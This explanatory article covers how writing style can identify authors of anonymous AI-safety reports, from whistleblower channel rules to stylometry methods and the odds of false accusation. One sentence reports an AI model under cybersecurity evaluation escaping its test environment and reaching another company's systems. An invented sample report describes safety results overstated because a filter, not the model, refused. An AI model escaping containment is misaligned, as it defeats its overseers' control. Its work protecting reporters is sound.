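# Language model stylometry and anonymous safety reporting

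## Anonymous safety reports and how their text can identify the writer

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style, often to find out who wrote a text. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can try to identify an author when a user asks them to. Many organisations let people report safety problems through channels that hide their name and network address, but the writing in a report may still identify the person who sent it.

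The term "safety report" covers any text that someone submits to a channel that promises anonymity. Some are incident reports, which describe something that has already gone wrong. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An engineer who saw the logs and wrote to a hotline would have filed an incident report. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the case to show how little protection an employee's warning would have had. A red-team finding describes a weakness that a tester provoked on purpose, such as a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* invites users to send such "jailbreaks" to an email address, which does not hide the sender's identity. A tester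 who thinks a company is withholding a finding may prefer an anonymous form.

Anonymous safety reports also include free-text survey answers. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page from a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI firms, quotes an anonymous employee on their company's whistleblowing procedures: "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Conventional whistleblower disclosures are another type. In July 2025, anonymous insiders at xAI leaked documents and Slack messages about "Project Skippy", in which the company asked more than 200 employees to record their own faces and conversations as training material for its model Grok. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) lists the case.

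People withhold their names mainly because they fear the consequences of reporting. Another employee in AIWI's survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Some people are dismissed after speaking up, though the reason is usually disputed. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch; the company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information, a charge they reject. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) cites these three dismissals as a reason not to rely on such self-policing. Koch runs AIWI and writes as an advocate. Neither case proves retaliation, but staff don't wait for proof when deciding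 whether to sign a report. When current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter on AI risk in June 2024, about half of the signers withheld their names, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The motive looks much the same outside AI, where *Increased Anonymous Reporting is a Signal Compliance Leaders Cannot Ignore* (Keating, 2026) links a rise in anonymous reporting to job insecurity and fear of retaliation.

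AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that in 95% of the retaliation cases the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) documented, the victim had first reported internally. This is weaker evidence against internal channels than it seems, because 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers also started internally, according to the same page, so most cases of any kind would begin there.

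### Channels for staff of AI companies

In September 2025, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, added a Labor Code section requiring a "large frontier developer" to run a reasonable internal process through which a "covered employee" can disclose information anonymously (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, 2025). The employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act's transparency rules. The company must update the reporter monthly on its investigation and, at least once a quarter, share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the reporter accuses.

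SB 53's definitions considerably narrow its whistleblower protections. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a large frontier developer takes in over $500 million a year and has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026 the institute counted OpenAI as the only publicly known company of that size, though there are probably more by now. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A court may have to decide whether that means a large part of the staff or only a few people on a safety team. The law doesn't cover contractors, although companies often hire them for red-teaming.

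The uncertainty affects anonymity as well as legal protection. If only a small group may use the channel, a reader knows before opening any report that its writer belongs to that group. The quarterly sharing can also weaken anonymity, because it brings disclosures to senior people who may know the writer. It is unclear from the section whether directors get the original wording or a summary. A monthly update is likely to draw a reply, which gives the reader more text by the same writer.

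In Europe, reporters can bypass their employer and go to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI governance, which opened a whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the tool's intended users. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, reporters can submit anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. The office's separate form for complaints from the public requires complainants to identify themselves, according to the Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page. Legal protection for users of the whistleblower tool was not due to apply until August 2026 (Digital Watch, *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*), so early reporters had to rely heavily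 on anonymity.

As of August 2026, no federal law in the United States specifically covered AI staff. Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act and a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill.

Among the companies, OpenAI has the most detailed published policy, the *Raising Concerns Policy* of January 12 (OpenAI, 2026). Staff can report orally or in writing through an anonymous "Integrity Line", and the compliance team can reply without learning who they are. The policy has a separate category for AI safety concerns, which includes gaps in red-teaming and insufficient safeguards against known misuse. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no commitment in it to the monthly updates or quarterly board reports that SB 53 requires. But OpenAI opens the line to all personnel, a much larger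 group than the statute requires, so more people could have written any given report.

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025, covering only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to AIWI, reports go through software from NAVEX, an outside supplier, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had still not published their policies. However, Google's code of conduct lists channels for raising concerns and includes a no-retaliation clause, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

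### Protecting the connection and protecting the text

A report is anonymous if nobody at the channel knows who wrote it, and it stays anonymous only if nobody can work out the name. A report is confidential if someone knows who wrote it and must not tell, so the protection depends on that person keeping the duty. A single policy can offer both. OpenAI runs an anonymous line, but its policy's appendix for Korea warns that the company may need to confirm the identity of people who report harassment, and promises to keep that information confidential.

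Most of the engineering behind anonymous channels protects the connection. The form may need no login, an outside firm may host it, or the reporter may reach it through Tor, a network that relays traffic so that the receiving site can't see its origin. OpenAI tells its staff that it has "no way to access the metadata to determine your identity", but the wording of a report isn't metadata. That wording also reaches people outside the compliance team, which reviews AI safety concerns with "relevant subject matter experts", who in a specialised field may well be the writer's colleagues.

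Wang (2023) points out in *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*, a survey of about two decades of research, that a disposable email address or a virtual private network doesn't protect against stylometry, because the analysis needs only the message. OpenAI comes closest to covering the text in its appendix for the European Union, where it promises not to share, without consent, "information from which their identity may be directly or indirectly deduced". AIWI notes that staff elsewhere get no such wording. The promise has exceptions where the law requires disclosure, and it restricts what authorised readers may tell others but can't stop them from recognising a colleague by their writing.

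### Style cues and content cues

In the invented report below, content cues (what the writer says) are in bold and style cues (how the writer says it) are in italics.

> **On the Tuesday before the launch review** I re-ran **the bio-misuse evaluation on the second checkpoint.** The headline score was fine, *whilst* the detail was not: **eleven of the refusals came from the output filter, not from the model.** *To be clear -- and I do want to be clear --* nobody lied. But the summary *which* went to leadership has "model refuses", *which it doesn't, really.* **I raised this in the review and the chair ruled it out of scope. I also asked for filter-off numbers last year.** *Happy to be wrong on this.*

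The writer complains that a test for help with biological weapons made the model look safer than it was, because a separate filter blocked dangerous answers that the model itself would have given. Suppose twelve people attended the review, three of them could run the test on that checkpoint (a saved version of the model), and one of those three had asked for results with the filter off the year before. The report's content alone would then point to one person.

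The italics mark style cues. "Whilst" suggests someone who learned British English. The double hyphens, the repeated "to be clear" and the slight backing off at the end are habits that probably also appear in the writer's chat messages. Other style cues are too common to mark, such as function words, the small grammatical words like "the", "to" and "not". People choose them with little attention, but a program can count them. Some cues belong to both kinds. If everyone else on the team calls the filter a "classifier", then "output filter" is both a habit of wording and a clue to where the writer used to work.

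The details that make a report useful are often the ones that identify its writer. Deleting the italicized passages would remove almost nothing useful from the report, but an investigator needs the date, the checkpoint and the count of eleven in the bold passages to check the claim. OpenAI tells staff that it might be unable to investigate a report that is too vague, and describes the discussion of AI safety concerns as "a high context endeavor".

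### Who is reading

How exposed the writer is depends on the candidate set (the people who, as far as the investigator knows, could have written the report) and the comparison writing (texts of known authorship that the investigator can compare with the report).

A manager who knows the team has perhaps five to fifteen candidates. The manager compares the report mostly with memories of how each person argues in meetings, who writes "whilst", and who complained about the filter last year. Those memories are enough to identify the writer of the sample report without any software.

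An employer with years of staff email and chat can compare a report with the writing of everyone on the payroll, or everyone with access to the project. No other reader has such rich material for comparison, since an office worker can produce tens of thousands of words a year. Wang explores this risk through a real lawsuit. Machine Zone, a mobile game company, sued the anonymous writer of a critical review on the employer-rating site Glassdoor and tried to make the site hand over identifying information. A trial court ordered the site to comply, but an appeals court reversed the order. Wang then imagines that the company had skipped the courts and compared the review with documents on its own computers. To simulate this, Wang took about 6,500 words from each of 17 authors in a research collection, held back one sample to represent the review, and used a simple program to compare function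 words. The program ranked the true author first, with a probability of 0.18, compared with 0.06 for a random guess.

One trial with one author is little evidence of how well the method works, and 0.18 would be a poor basis for accusing anyone. The legal side of the example is more informative, because Machine Zone needed a judge's help to get Glassdoor's records but already had its employees' memos.

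Journalists, competitors and online crowds can usually compare an anonymous report only with public writing, such as papers, blog posts and forum comments. They also have no definite list of candidates, because the writer could be anyone who works or has worked at the company, or perhaps at a partner. *StegoStylo* (Dilworth, 2026) describes a similar scenario, in which a whistleblower has published many activist texts under a known name and opponents compare each new anonymous text with them. The risk depends heavily on how much the writer has published, so a researcher with a long-running blog is far more exposed than an engineer who has never published anything. Outsiders also can't do much with internal details like "the Tuesday before the launch review", so they rely more on style and on any opinions the writer has already aired in public.

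Anyone with access to a leading language model may be able to try to identify the writer of an anonymous report without a list of suspects or a collection of their old texts. The candidates are in effect everyone whose writing was in the model's training data or can be found by searching the web, and the model can compare the report with that same writing. Experiments have to establish how often this yields the right name, but clearly more people can now try, because the attempt requires no authority over the reporter and no training in statistics. An employer can also combine a leading model with a manager's knowledge and its own archive.

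### Attribution, verification, precision and recall

Authorship attribution means naming the author of a text, with or without a list of candidates. Authorship verification means deciding whether two texts have the same author. If the real writer isn't on the list used for attribution, a method that must always choose will name someone who didn't write the text. Wang explains that researchers deal with this by letting the method answer "none of these" or give no answer when its confidence is low, or by running a separate verification for each candidate.

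Once a method may decline to answer, a single accuracy figure stops being enough. Precision is the share of named authors who are the right ones, and recall is the share of all authors whom the method correctly names. Take 200 anonymous reports by 200 different people. A program declines on 160 of them and names an author for the other 40, correctly in 36 cases. Then

precision = 36 / 40 = 90%, and recall = 36 / 200 = 18%.

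At a recall of 18%, most of the 200 writers keep their anonymity, but 36 lose it. The method gives a name in 40 cases and is right in 36 of them, and an employer might well think that accuracy good enough to act on. In the other four cases, suspicion falls on someone who did not write the report.

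## Measuring writing style before language models

Long before language models, researchers identified authors by counting small features of their writing, such as how often they used "to" or "upon". They tested these methods on political essays, novels, blogs, emails and product reviews, and mostly already knew who had written them. They did not test the methods on safety reports, so the accuracy figures don't measure the risk to a reporter today.

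### Counting function words in the Federalist Papers

In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 77 anonymous newspaper essays urging New York to ratify the US Constitution. Historians later disagreed about whether Hamilton or Madison had written 12 of them. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, tried to identify the author by counting words. Sentence length was no help, since the average was 34.55 words in Hamilton's known papers and 34.59 in Madison's. But Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison about once in six thousand.

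The two statisticians distrusted words like "war", which any writer uses more in an essay on armies than in one on voting. They preferred function words, because their rates change much less with the subject. To combine the evidence from many words they used Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating odds:

final odds = initial odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a word count if one man wrote the paper, divided by its probability if the other did. In their illustration, Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times. If a 2,000-word paper contains the word four times, the probability of that count is 0.00158 if Hamilton is the author and 0.0153 if Madison is, which favours Madison by about 10 to 1. If words occur independently, their ratios multiply, so many words that each provide weak evidence can together provide strong evidence.

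The main analysis compared how often 30 words appeared in the disputed papers and in roughly 100,000 words of known writing by each man. It favoured Madison for all 12 papers. The evidence was weakest for No. 55, where the odds were 80 to 1 after Mosteller and Wallace reduced them to allow for flaws in their model. For other papers, the calculated odds ran to millions to one. Mosteller and Wallace warned readers not to take those odds at face value, because a mistake in the calculations or heavy revision of one man's draft by the other was more likely than such odds allowed.

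In a separate analysis, they chose 20 words, set their weights using about half of the known papers, and then scored the other half. The gap between the two authors shrank from 6.9 standard deviations to 4.5. The words they had marked most likely to depend on topic lost most of their value (from 1.3 to 0.3), while "upon" did slightly better. Many later authorship studies had the same problem with topic words.

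Conditions for attribution were much more favorable than a hotline's, because there were only two candidates, both with plenty of known writing in a similar style, and each disputed paper ran to a thousand words or more. Even so, editing had altered some of the evidence. "Whilst" was one of Madison's marker words, but Hamilton himself had added one of its two uses in Federalist No. 51 while preparing a book edition.

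### Burrows's Delta

In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows proposed a simpler measure that works with any number of candidates. Delta (Δ) is the average difference between two texts in their use of common words, after a correction for how much each word's rate normally varies:

Δ = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(report) − zᵢ(author)|, where zᵢ = (pᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here n is the number of words compared, pᵢ is the rate of word i in a text, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that rate across the whole collection of texts. *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) shows that the mean drops out when one z-score is subtracted from another, so each word contributes the difference between its rates in the two texts, divided by σᵢ.

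The invented figures below compare an anonymous report with two candidates. Rates are per thousand words, and the last two columns give each word's contribution.

| Word | Report | Author A | Author B | σ | Report and A | Report and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 52 | 54 | 64 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| but | 8 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| which | 7 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Δ(A) = (0.2 + 2.0 + 2.0) / 3 = 1.4

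Δ(B) = (1.2 + 0.5 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.9

Author B has the lower Delta, so the investigator picks B. Without dividing by σ, the investigator would pick Author A, whose raw differences add up to 10 against 15 for B, because "the" is so common that its differences outweigh those of the other two words. Burrows used 150 words, and dividing by σ gave them equal weight, as *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'* explains. Pronin and Kazartsev tried several variants of Delta on 639 Russian literary works by 89 authors, and the best ones performed steadily with anything from 500 to 2,000 words.

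Some candidate always has the lowest Delta, even if the real writer isn't on the list. Stein and Argamon, in *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta*, add that the method suits only texts of a single well-defined type, which rules out comparing a hotline report with a novel, and probably with chat messages. Literary scholars still use Delta to explore collections, and similar counts helped identify J. K. Rowling as the author of a pseudonymous crime novel.

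### Character n-grams, classifiers and embeddings

A character n-gram is a run of n characters. The three-character runs in "whilst" are "whi", "hil", "ils" and "lst". Counting these runs picks up spelling ("organisation" or "organization"), verb endings and punctuation without anyone having to list them first. It also picks up pieces of topic words. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2026), a second survey by the same author, gives "bio" as an example, and the invented report about a "bio-misuse evaluation" contains that run.

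A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each feature. One common type treats each text as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, then finds the boundary that best separates one author's points from everyone else's. Abbasi and Chen (2008) used several hundred hand-chosen features and a few thousand words of known writing per author. According to Wang, they identified the right author among 50 candidates more than 90% of the time.

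More recent methods let a neural network find the features. An author embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes from someone's writing, so that texts by the same person get similar lists. *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021) introduced LUAR, which produces 512 numbers. It builds on a small language model that encodes sentences but can't hold a conversation. The training data came from a million Reddit users with at least 100 comments each. At every step, the network received two collections of comments from each of 128 users, and training made the embeddings of the same person's collections more similar and those of different people's collections less similar.

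To test the network, the researchers gave it a sample of writing, ranked the candidates by similarity and checked whether the right one was in the top eight. This happened 65.6% of the time on Reddit, against 10.3% for a simple comparison of vocabulary. A version trained on Amazon reviews scored 82.5% on Amazon but only 23.7% on Reddit. The researchers concluded that such models are "not universal".

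Embeddings also make a match harder to explain. *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* (2025) compared LUAR and other networks with a set of readable grammatical features. The features did better than chance but consistently worse than the networks. A system that combined the two did about as well as a network alone, so an investigator can get a match that is about as reliable and still see some of the writing habits behind it.

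### Searching among 100,000 bloggers

Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) came closest to the position of an outsider with no short list of suspects. In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, they worked with 100,000 authors, while earlier work that relied on style alone had handled about 300. They warn in the abstract that stylometry may unmask a whistleblower who doesn't disguise their style.

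Narayanan describes the design in a blog post, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012). The researchers removed three random posts from a blog, treated them as anonymous, and ranked all 100,000 blogs by how well they matched those posts. They turned each post into about 1,200 numbers describing features such as the rate of words in capitals and the grammar of its sentences. To limit the influence of topic, they counted only function words and other features with little connection to the subject.

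The right blog came first in about 20% of trials, whereas a random guess would succeed once in 100,000. In 35% of trials it was among the top 20, a list short enough for a person to check by hand. For bloggers with 40 to 50 known posts, about twice the average, the right blog came first in 30–35% of trials.

The results became more worrying when the program could decline to answer. Precision rose from 20% to over 80%, while recall fell by half, to about 10%. If the program ran on all 100,000 bloggers with exactly 80% precision and 10% recall, it would name 12,500 people, 10,000 of them correctly.

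These tests all compared a blog with itself. In a harder test, the researchers took about 2,000 pairs of blogs, each pair written by one person, and used one blog as the anonymous text to search for the other. The correct blog ranked first about 12% of the time. Abstaining raised precision to just over 50% but again halved recall, so nearly half of the names given would still be wrong. This test is the better guide to an outsider's chances, since a reporter's public writing is rarely another safety report. But it used a whole blog as the anonymous text, and few reporters write that much.

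### Short reports and long lists of candidates

Word rates are unstable in short texts. The invented bio-misuse report has about 90 words and uses "which" twice, or about 22 times per thousand words. That rate is more than eight standard deviations from either author's, based on the figures in the Delta table, but deleting one "which" would halve it.

Eder (2015), whose results Wang reports, measured how much text such methods need by testing samples of different lengths. For English novels the minimum was about 5,000 words, and at 1,000 words more than 60% of attributions were false. Wang's own standard, in a survey of defences, is looser. It requires several thousand words of known writing per candidate and usually at least several hundred words of anonymous text. Most incident reports and nearly all survey comments would be shorter than Eder's minimum, and many would be shorter than Wang's.

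Newer methods need less text. On a German benchmark for authorship verification, systems scored about 0.78 with 25 words and nearly 1 with 900 (Kiefer and colleagues, 2026, cited by Wang). The score combines precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1. These results don't contradict Eder's, because verification is a different task from picking one novelist out of many.

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) tested LUAR on blogs and measured its AUC, the chance that a pair of texts by one author scores higher than a pair by two authors. LUAR reached 0.76 with one post and 0.96 with five, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A reporter who answers a series of follow-up questions moves from the one-post case towards the five-post case.

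The number of candidates matters about as much. According to Wang, a method based on character trigrams identified the right author in one collection about 80% of the time from two candidates and 11% of the time from 145, which is still about 16 times better than guessing.

### When a classifier learns the topic

Suppose an employer trains a classifier on the email of two engineers, one who tests models for biological risks and one who runs data centres. The classifier can separate them perfectly by words like "pathogen" and "cooling" without learning anything about how either writes. It will still look highly accurate if the employer tests it on more of the engineers' email.

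Researchers expose this by changing the topic between training and testing. Bischoff and colleagues (2020) swapped the fictional worlds that fan fiction writers wrote about, so that each writer's test stories were set in a world the classifier had seen only in someone else's stories. The accuracy of a classifier using character trigrams fell from 100% to 44.6%, as Wang reports. The accuracy of a different type of classifier fell from 98.9% to 67.4%.

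In *The Topic Confusion Task*, Altakrori and Cheung (2021) used a similar swap to sort errors by cause. One group of authors writes about topic 1 in the training texts and topic 2 in the test texts, and a second group does the reverse. If the classifier attributes a text to someone in the wrong group, it has probably relied on topic. If it picks the wrong person in the right group, it has failed to tell their styles apart. Features based on parts of speech, such as the order of nouns and verbs, were the least prone to topic errors. BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models, did worse than plain counts of words and short phrases.

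Function words can also vary with topic. In a study of Greek newspaper articles by two writers (Mikros and Argiri, 2007), four of the ten frequent function words varied significantly with topic. When the researchers kept only 22 features that seemed topic-neutral, a classifier could no longer tell culture articles from politics articles (49% accuracy, no better than chance), but it still identified the right writer 93% of the time, down from 96%. Wang cites the study as a warning about topic. It is also good evidence that style can identify a writer without topic cues, at least when there are only two candidates.

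A test labelled "cross-topic" can still fail to control for topic. On one such benchmark, a model that used only content words reached an AUC of 0.95. Wegmann and colleagues (2022) tried a stricter check on Reddit comments, also described by Wang. Their model scored 0.79 when the pairs by different authors could come from anywhere on the site, but 0.58 when both comments came from the same conversation. Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, call the automatic separation of style from content a "possibly insurmountable" problem.

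A change of genre can reduce the accuracy of authorship attribution more than a change of topic. Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues (2009) had 21 students write on six topics in six genres. Accuracy was 94% when the test texts were on a new topic and 82% when they were in a new genre. Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016), in *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments*, likewise found that leading methods did worse when the known and anonymous texts came from different platforms. The problem persists. Wang reports that on a 2026 benchmark covering ten languages and 66 genres, the best of 50 models placed the true author in its top five only 26% of the time.

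An employer who compares a formal report with chat messages faces the same change of genre. The possible authors also resemble people in one Reddit conversation, because they all write about the same models and the same launch. A classifier trained on their messages may attribute a report about biological risks to whoever writes most about that subject, mostly because of topic rather than style. The result is correct if that person sent the report, but if someone from another team noticed the problem and reported it, the classifier identifies a colleague who wasn't involved.

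## How much a style match proves inside a small organisation

The chance that a style match points to the wrong colleague depends on both the accuracy of the test and the number of colleagues. A test that can expose a writer in a team of ten may leave them fairly well hidden in a company of 200.

### Bits of identity

A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer that rules out half the candidates. Identifying one of N equally likely people takes log₂ N bits, which is about 7.6 bits for 200 staff and 3.3 for ten. EFF, a digital-rights group, estimates that identifying one person among everyone on Earth takes about 33 bits. A fact that is true of a fraction p of the candidates provides −log₂ p bits.

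Content cues can supply the whole amount. Suppose the writer of the invented bio-misuse report works at a company of 200. Twelve people attended the launch review, so that cue supplies log₂(200/12) = 4.06 bits. Three of the twelve could run the test, which adds 2 bits, and one of those three had asked for filter-off results, which adds 1.58. The total is 7.64 bits, exactly log₂ 200. (An employer that breaks down survey results by team gives away some of these bits before anyone reads a comment.)

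Bits add up like this only when the facts are independent. In EFF's example, a birthday gives 8.5 bits and a star sign 3.6, but someone who knows the birthday learns nothing from the star sign. "Whilst" and "organisation" overlap similarly, because both suggest British English.

### One match among 200 people, or among ten

A style match changes the odds that a candidate wrote an anonymous report, but it doesn't prove authorship. Multiplying the odds before the test (the prior odds) by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it (the posterior odds), as with the Federalist Papers.

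The following example is illustrative, and its rates are invented. A test flags the true author with probability 0.70 and each other person with probability 0.02, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.70 / 0.02 = 35. If all 200 staff are equally likely to have written the report, then for any one flagged person

posterior odds = (1/199) × 35 = 0.18, and probability = 0.18 / 1.18 = 0.15.

Counting the people flagged gives the same answer. On average, the test flags 0.7 authors and about 4 other people (199 × 0.02), so authors make up about 15% of those flagged (0.7 / 4.7).

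If content cues have narrowed the field to ten, the odds become (1/9) × 35 = 3.9, and the probability is 0.80. This is the same test, with 70% recall in both cases, but its precision rises from 15% to 80% because there are fewer people for it to flag by mistake. Anyone applying an experiment's precision figure to a workplace therefore has to adjust it for the number of candidates.

Even evidence much stronger than a style match can be too weak to identify the source when there are many candidates. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* gives the example of a search of 100,000 equally likely guns, in which a likelihood ratio of 10,000 leaves odds of only 1 to 10 that a matching gun fired the shot.

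The 2% rate is the probability that an innocent person is flagged, whereas the probability that a flagged person is innocent is 85% here. Reading the 2% rate as "a 98% chance that she wrote it" confuses the two. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* describes the courtroom version of this mistake, known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

The probability also depends on the results for everyone else. If the test flags exactly one of the 200 staff, the probability that this person is the author rises to 0.36, because the other 199 are less likely to be the author when the test doesn't flag them. The flagged person is still probably not the author, even though a single match can look conclusive. In the team of ten, a single flag gives a probability of 0.93.

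### Two reports by the same writer

Reporters often write more than once, and a secure inbox lets the people running the channel see which messages came from the same reporter. If the test flags the same person for two reports, and its errors are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply to 35 × 35 = 1,225. Among 200 staff, the odds that this person wrote both reports are then 1,225/199 = 6.2 to 1, a probability of 0.86. Requiring two matches lowers recall, because the test flags the true author both times in only 49% of cases.

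Independence means that a colleague wrongly flagged for one report is no more likely than anyone else to be wrongly flagged for the other. This is seldom true. If the test flagged her because she writes "whilst" and works on biological risks, another report by the same writer on the same subject will probably resemble her writing too. Suppose that, on the second report, the test again flags 90% of the authors it correctly flagged on the first, but also half of the people it wrongly flagged. The second flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and the probability after both reports is 0.24 instead of the 0.86 that independence would give.

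There is some indirect evidence that errors repeat. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 name the writers of the same Reddit comments in five separate runs. It was right about 31% of the time in each. If its errors had been independent, it would have been wrong in all five runs for about 16% of comments and right in all five for 0.3%. The actual figures were 63.2% and 25%. Because every run used the same comments, this doesn't show how strongly errors on two different reports would be linked. But the model almost never recognised users it knew nothing about, and a second comment from one of them would hardly have helped.

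### When the writer is not on the list

So far the author has always been among the candidates. Suppose instead that a contractor wrote the report and the employer runs the test on its 200 employees. Every flag is then wrong, but the test still flags four people on average, and at least one person in 98% of such searches. It would flag 4.7 on average if the author were on the list, so the employer can't tell from the number of flags that the author is missing. With a list of ten that omits the author, the test wrongly flags someone less often, since it flags nobody 82% of the time.

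Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, who varied both the length of the list and the chance that the author was on it, give a formula for methods that name either one person or nobody:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

Here π is the probability that the author is on the list. If the author is on it, the method names the right person with probability TPR and a wrong one with probability FMR. If the author isn't, the method still names someone with probability FPIR. With invented rates of 0.70 for TPR, 0.10 for FMR and 0.20 for FPIR, precision (the share of namings that are correct) is 88% when π is 1, 70% when π is 0.5 and 27% when π is 0.1.

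An employer rarely knows π. The European Commission's whistleblower tool accepts reports from contractors and shareholders, who may not appear on any staff list. Content cues can also mislead, because someone who heard about the eleven refusals secondhand could have reported them. In *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* (2022), Grant wants analysts to ask, before accepting a case, whether the list of candidates is closed and who is responsible for showing that it is.

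A safety report may also have more than one author. Grant describes how Russia challenged a $50 billion arbitration award, partly on the basis of a style analysis which concluded that the tribunal's assistant had written more than half of the award's sections. Grant was one of two linguists who criticised the analysis for assuming that each section had a single author, and in 2020 an appeal court in The Hague largely agreed. A report that three colleagues drafted together, or that a lawyer edited, would raise the same problem.

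### Exposure and false accusation

An employer may act on a probability of 0.15 even though it doesn't prove who wrote the report. The style match has raised the probability that a flagged employee is the author from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 7, and the employer now has around five people to look into. It can check which of them opened the evaluation file, or watch how each reacts to a question about the launch review. It can also skip the inquiry and leave all five off the next project, which would punish the reporter 70% of the time and about four other people every time. None of them could easily show that the match was the reason. The employee in AIWI's survey who expected indirect consequences was describing something like this.

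Style evidence can have serious effects before anyone tests it, even in a criminal case. In 2004 the London police had forty hours to link a terrorism suspect, Dhiren Barot, to a document or release him. Grant led the linguists who compared the texts, and according to his book the police charged Barot on the linguistic evidence alone. Barot pleaded guilty before the trial, so no court examined that evidence. Grant still thinks Barot wrote the document, and other evidence supports the plea, but he now says the team used unvalidated features and did too little to guard against bias. A company's internal inquiry would probably face even less scrutiny.

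The 2% rate at which the test wrongly flags people is an average, and the risk is higher for a colleague who shares the reporter's background and job. Suppose the test would flag one such colleague with probability 0.20 when someone else on the team of ten wrote the report. If it flags him, the likelihood ratio is 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5, so the probability that he is the author is 0.28. An employer who used the average rate would calculate 0.80.

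He would also find it hard to clear himself. His denial would prove little, because the real author would also deny writing the report, and running the test again would probably repeat the error. The real author could clear him by coming forward, but would then lose the promised anonymity.

Prior suspicion makes such mistakes more likely. Grant cites an experiment in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints from their own past cases. When they were also given a story about where the prints came from, they contradicted their earlier judgement in two thirds of cases. He recommends that analysts list the habits in each candidate's known writing before they open the disputed text, and that a separate case manager withhold the background from the analysts. A manager who reads a report and immediately thinks of one person has read the disputed text first and already knows the background.

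### Unknown error rates and how to state the evidence

The 0.70 and the 0.02 have to come from tests on texts like the ones in question, not from probability theory, and small errors in them matter a great deal. The table keeps the chance of flagging the true author at 0.70 and changes only the rate of false flags.

| Chance of flagging each other person | Flagged person is the author, among 200 | Flagged person is the author, among 10 |
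|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

False-flag rates this low are hard to measure. A test that produces no false flags in 150 independent trials could still have a true rate of 2%. Ideally, researchers would test on real safety reports whose writers they know, but anonymity makes such reports hard to collect. Lermen and colleagues make the same point about pseudonymous accounts online.

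Forensic linguists have a similar shortage of data, which affects how they can present their findings. Grant argues that an expert should estimate how probable the shared features are if the suspect wrote the text, and how probable they are if someone else from the relevant population did, rather than declare a match. If everyone on an evaluation team writes "checkpoint" and "filter-off", finding both in a suspect's email is little evidence of authorship. In the illustrative example, the expert would report that a flag is 35 times more probable if this person is the author than if they are not, and leave the prior odds to the court. Inside a company, the same manager may well estimate both that ratio and the prior odds.

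Few experts put a number on the strength of a style match. Ishihara has calculated likelihood ratios for text in experiments, but as of 2022 Grant knew of no reported use of them in casework on written texts. Grant also cites studies in which judges and forensic scientists understood likelihood ratios poorly, and mock jurors tended to treat weak evidence of guilt as a sign of innocence.

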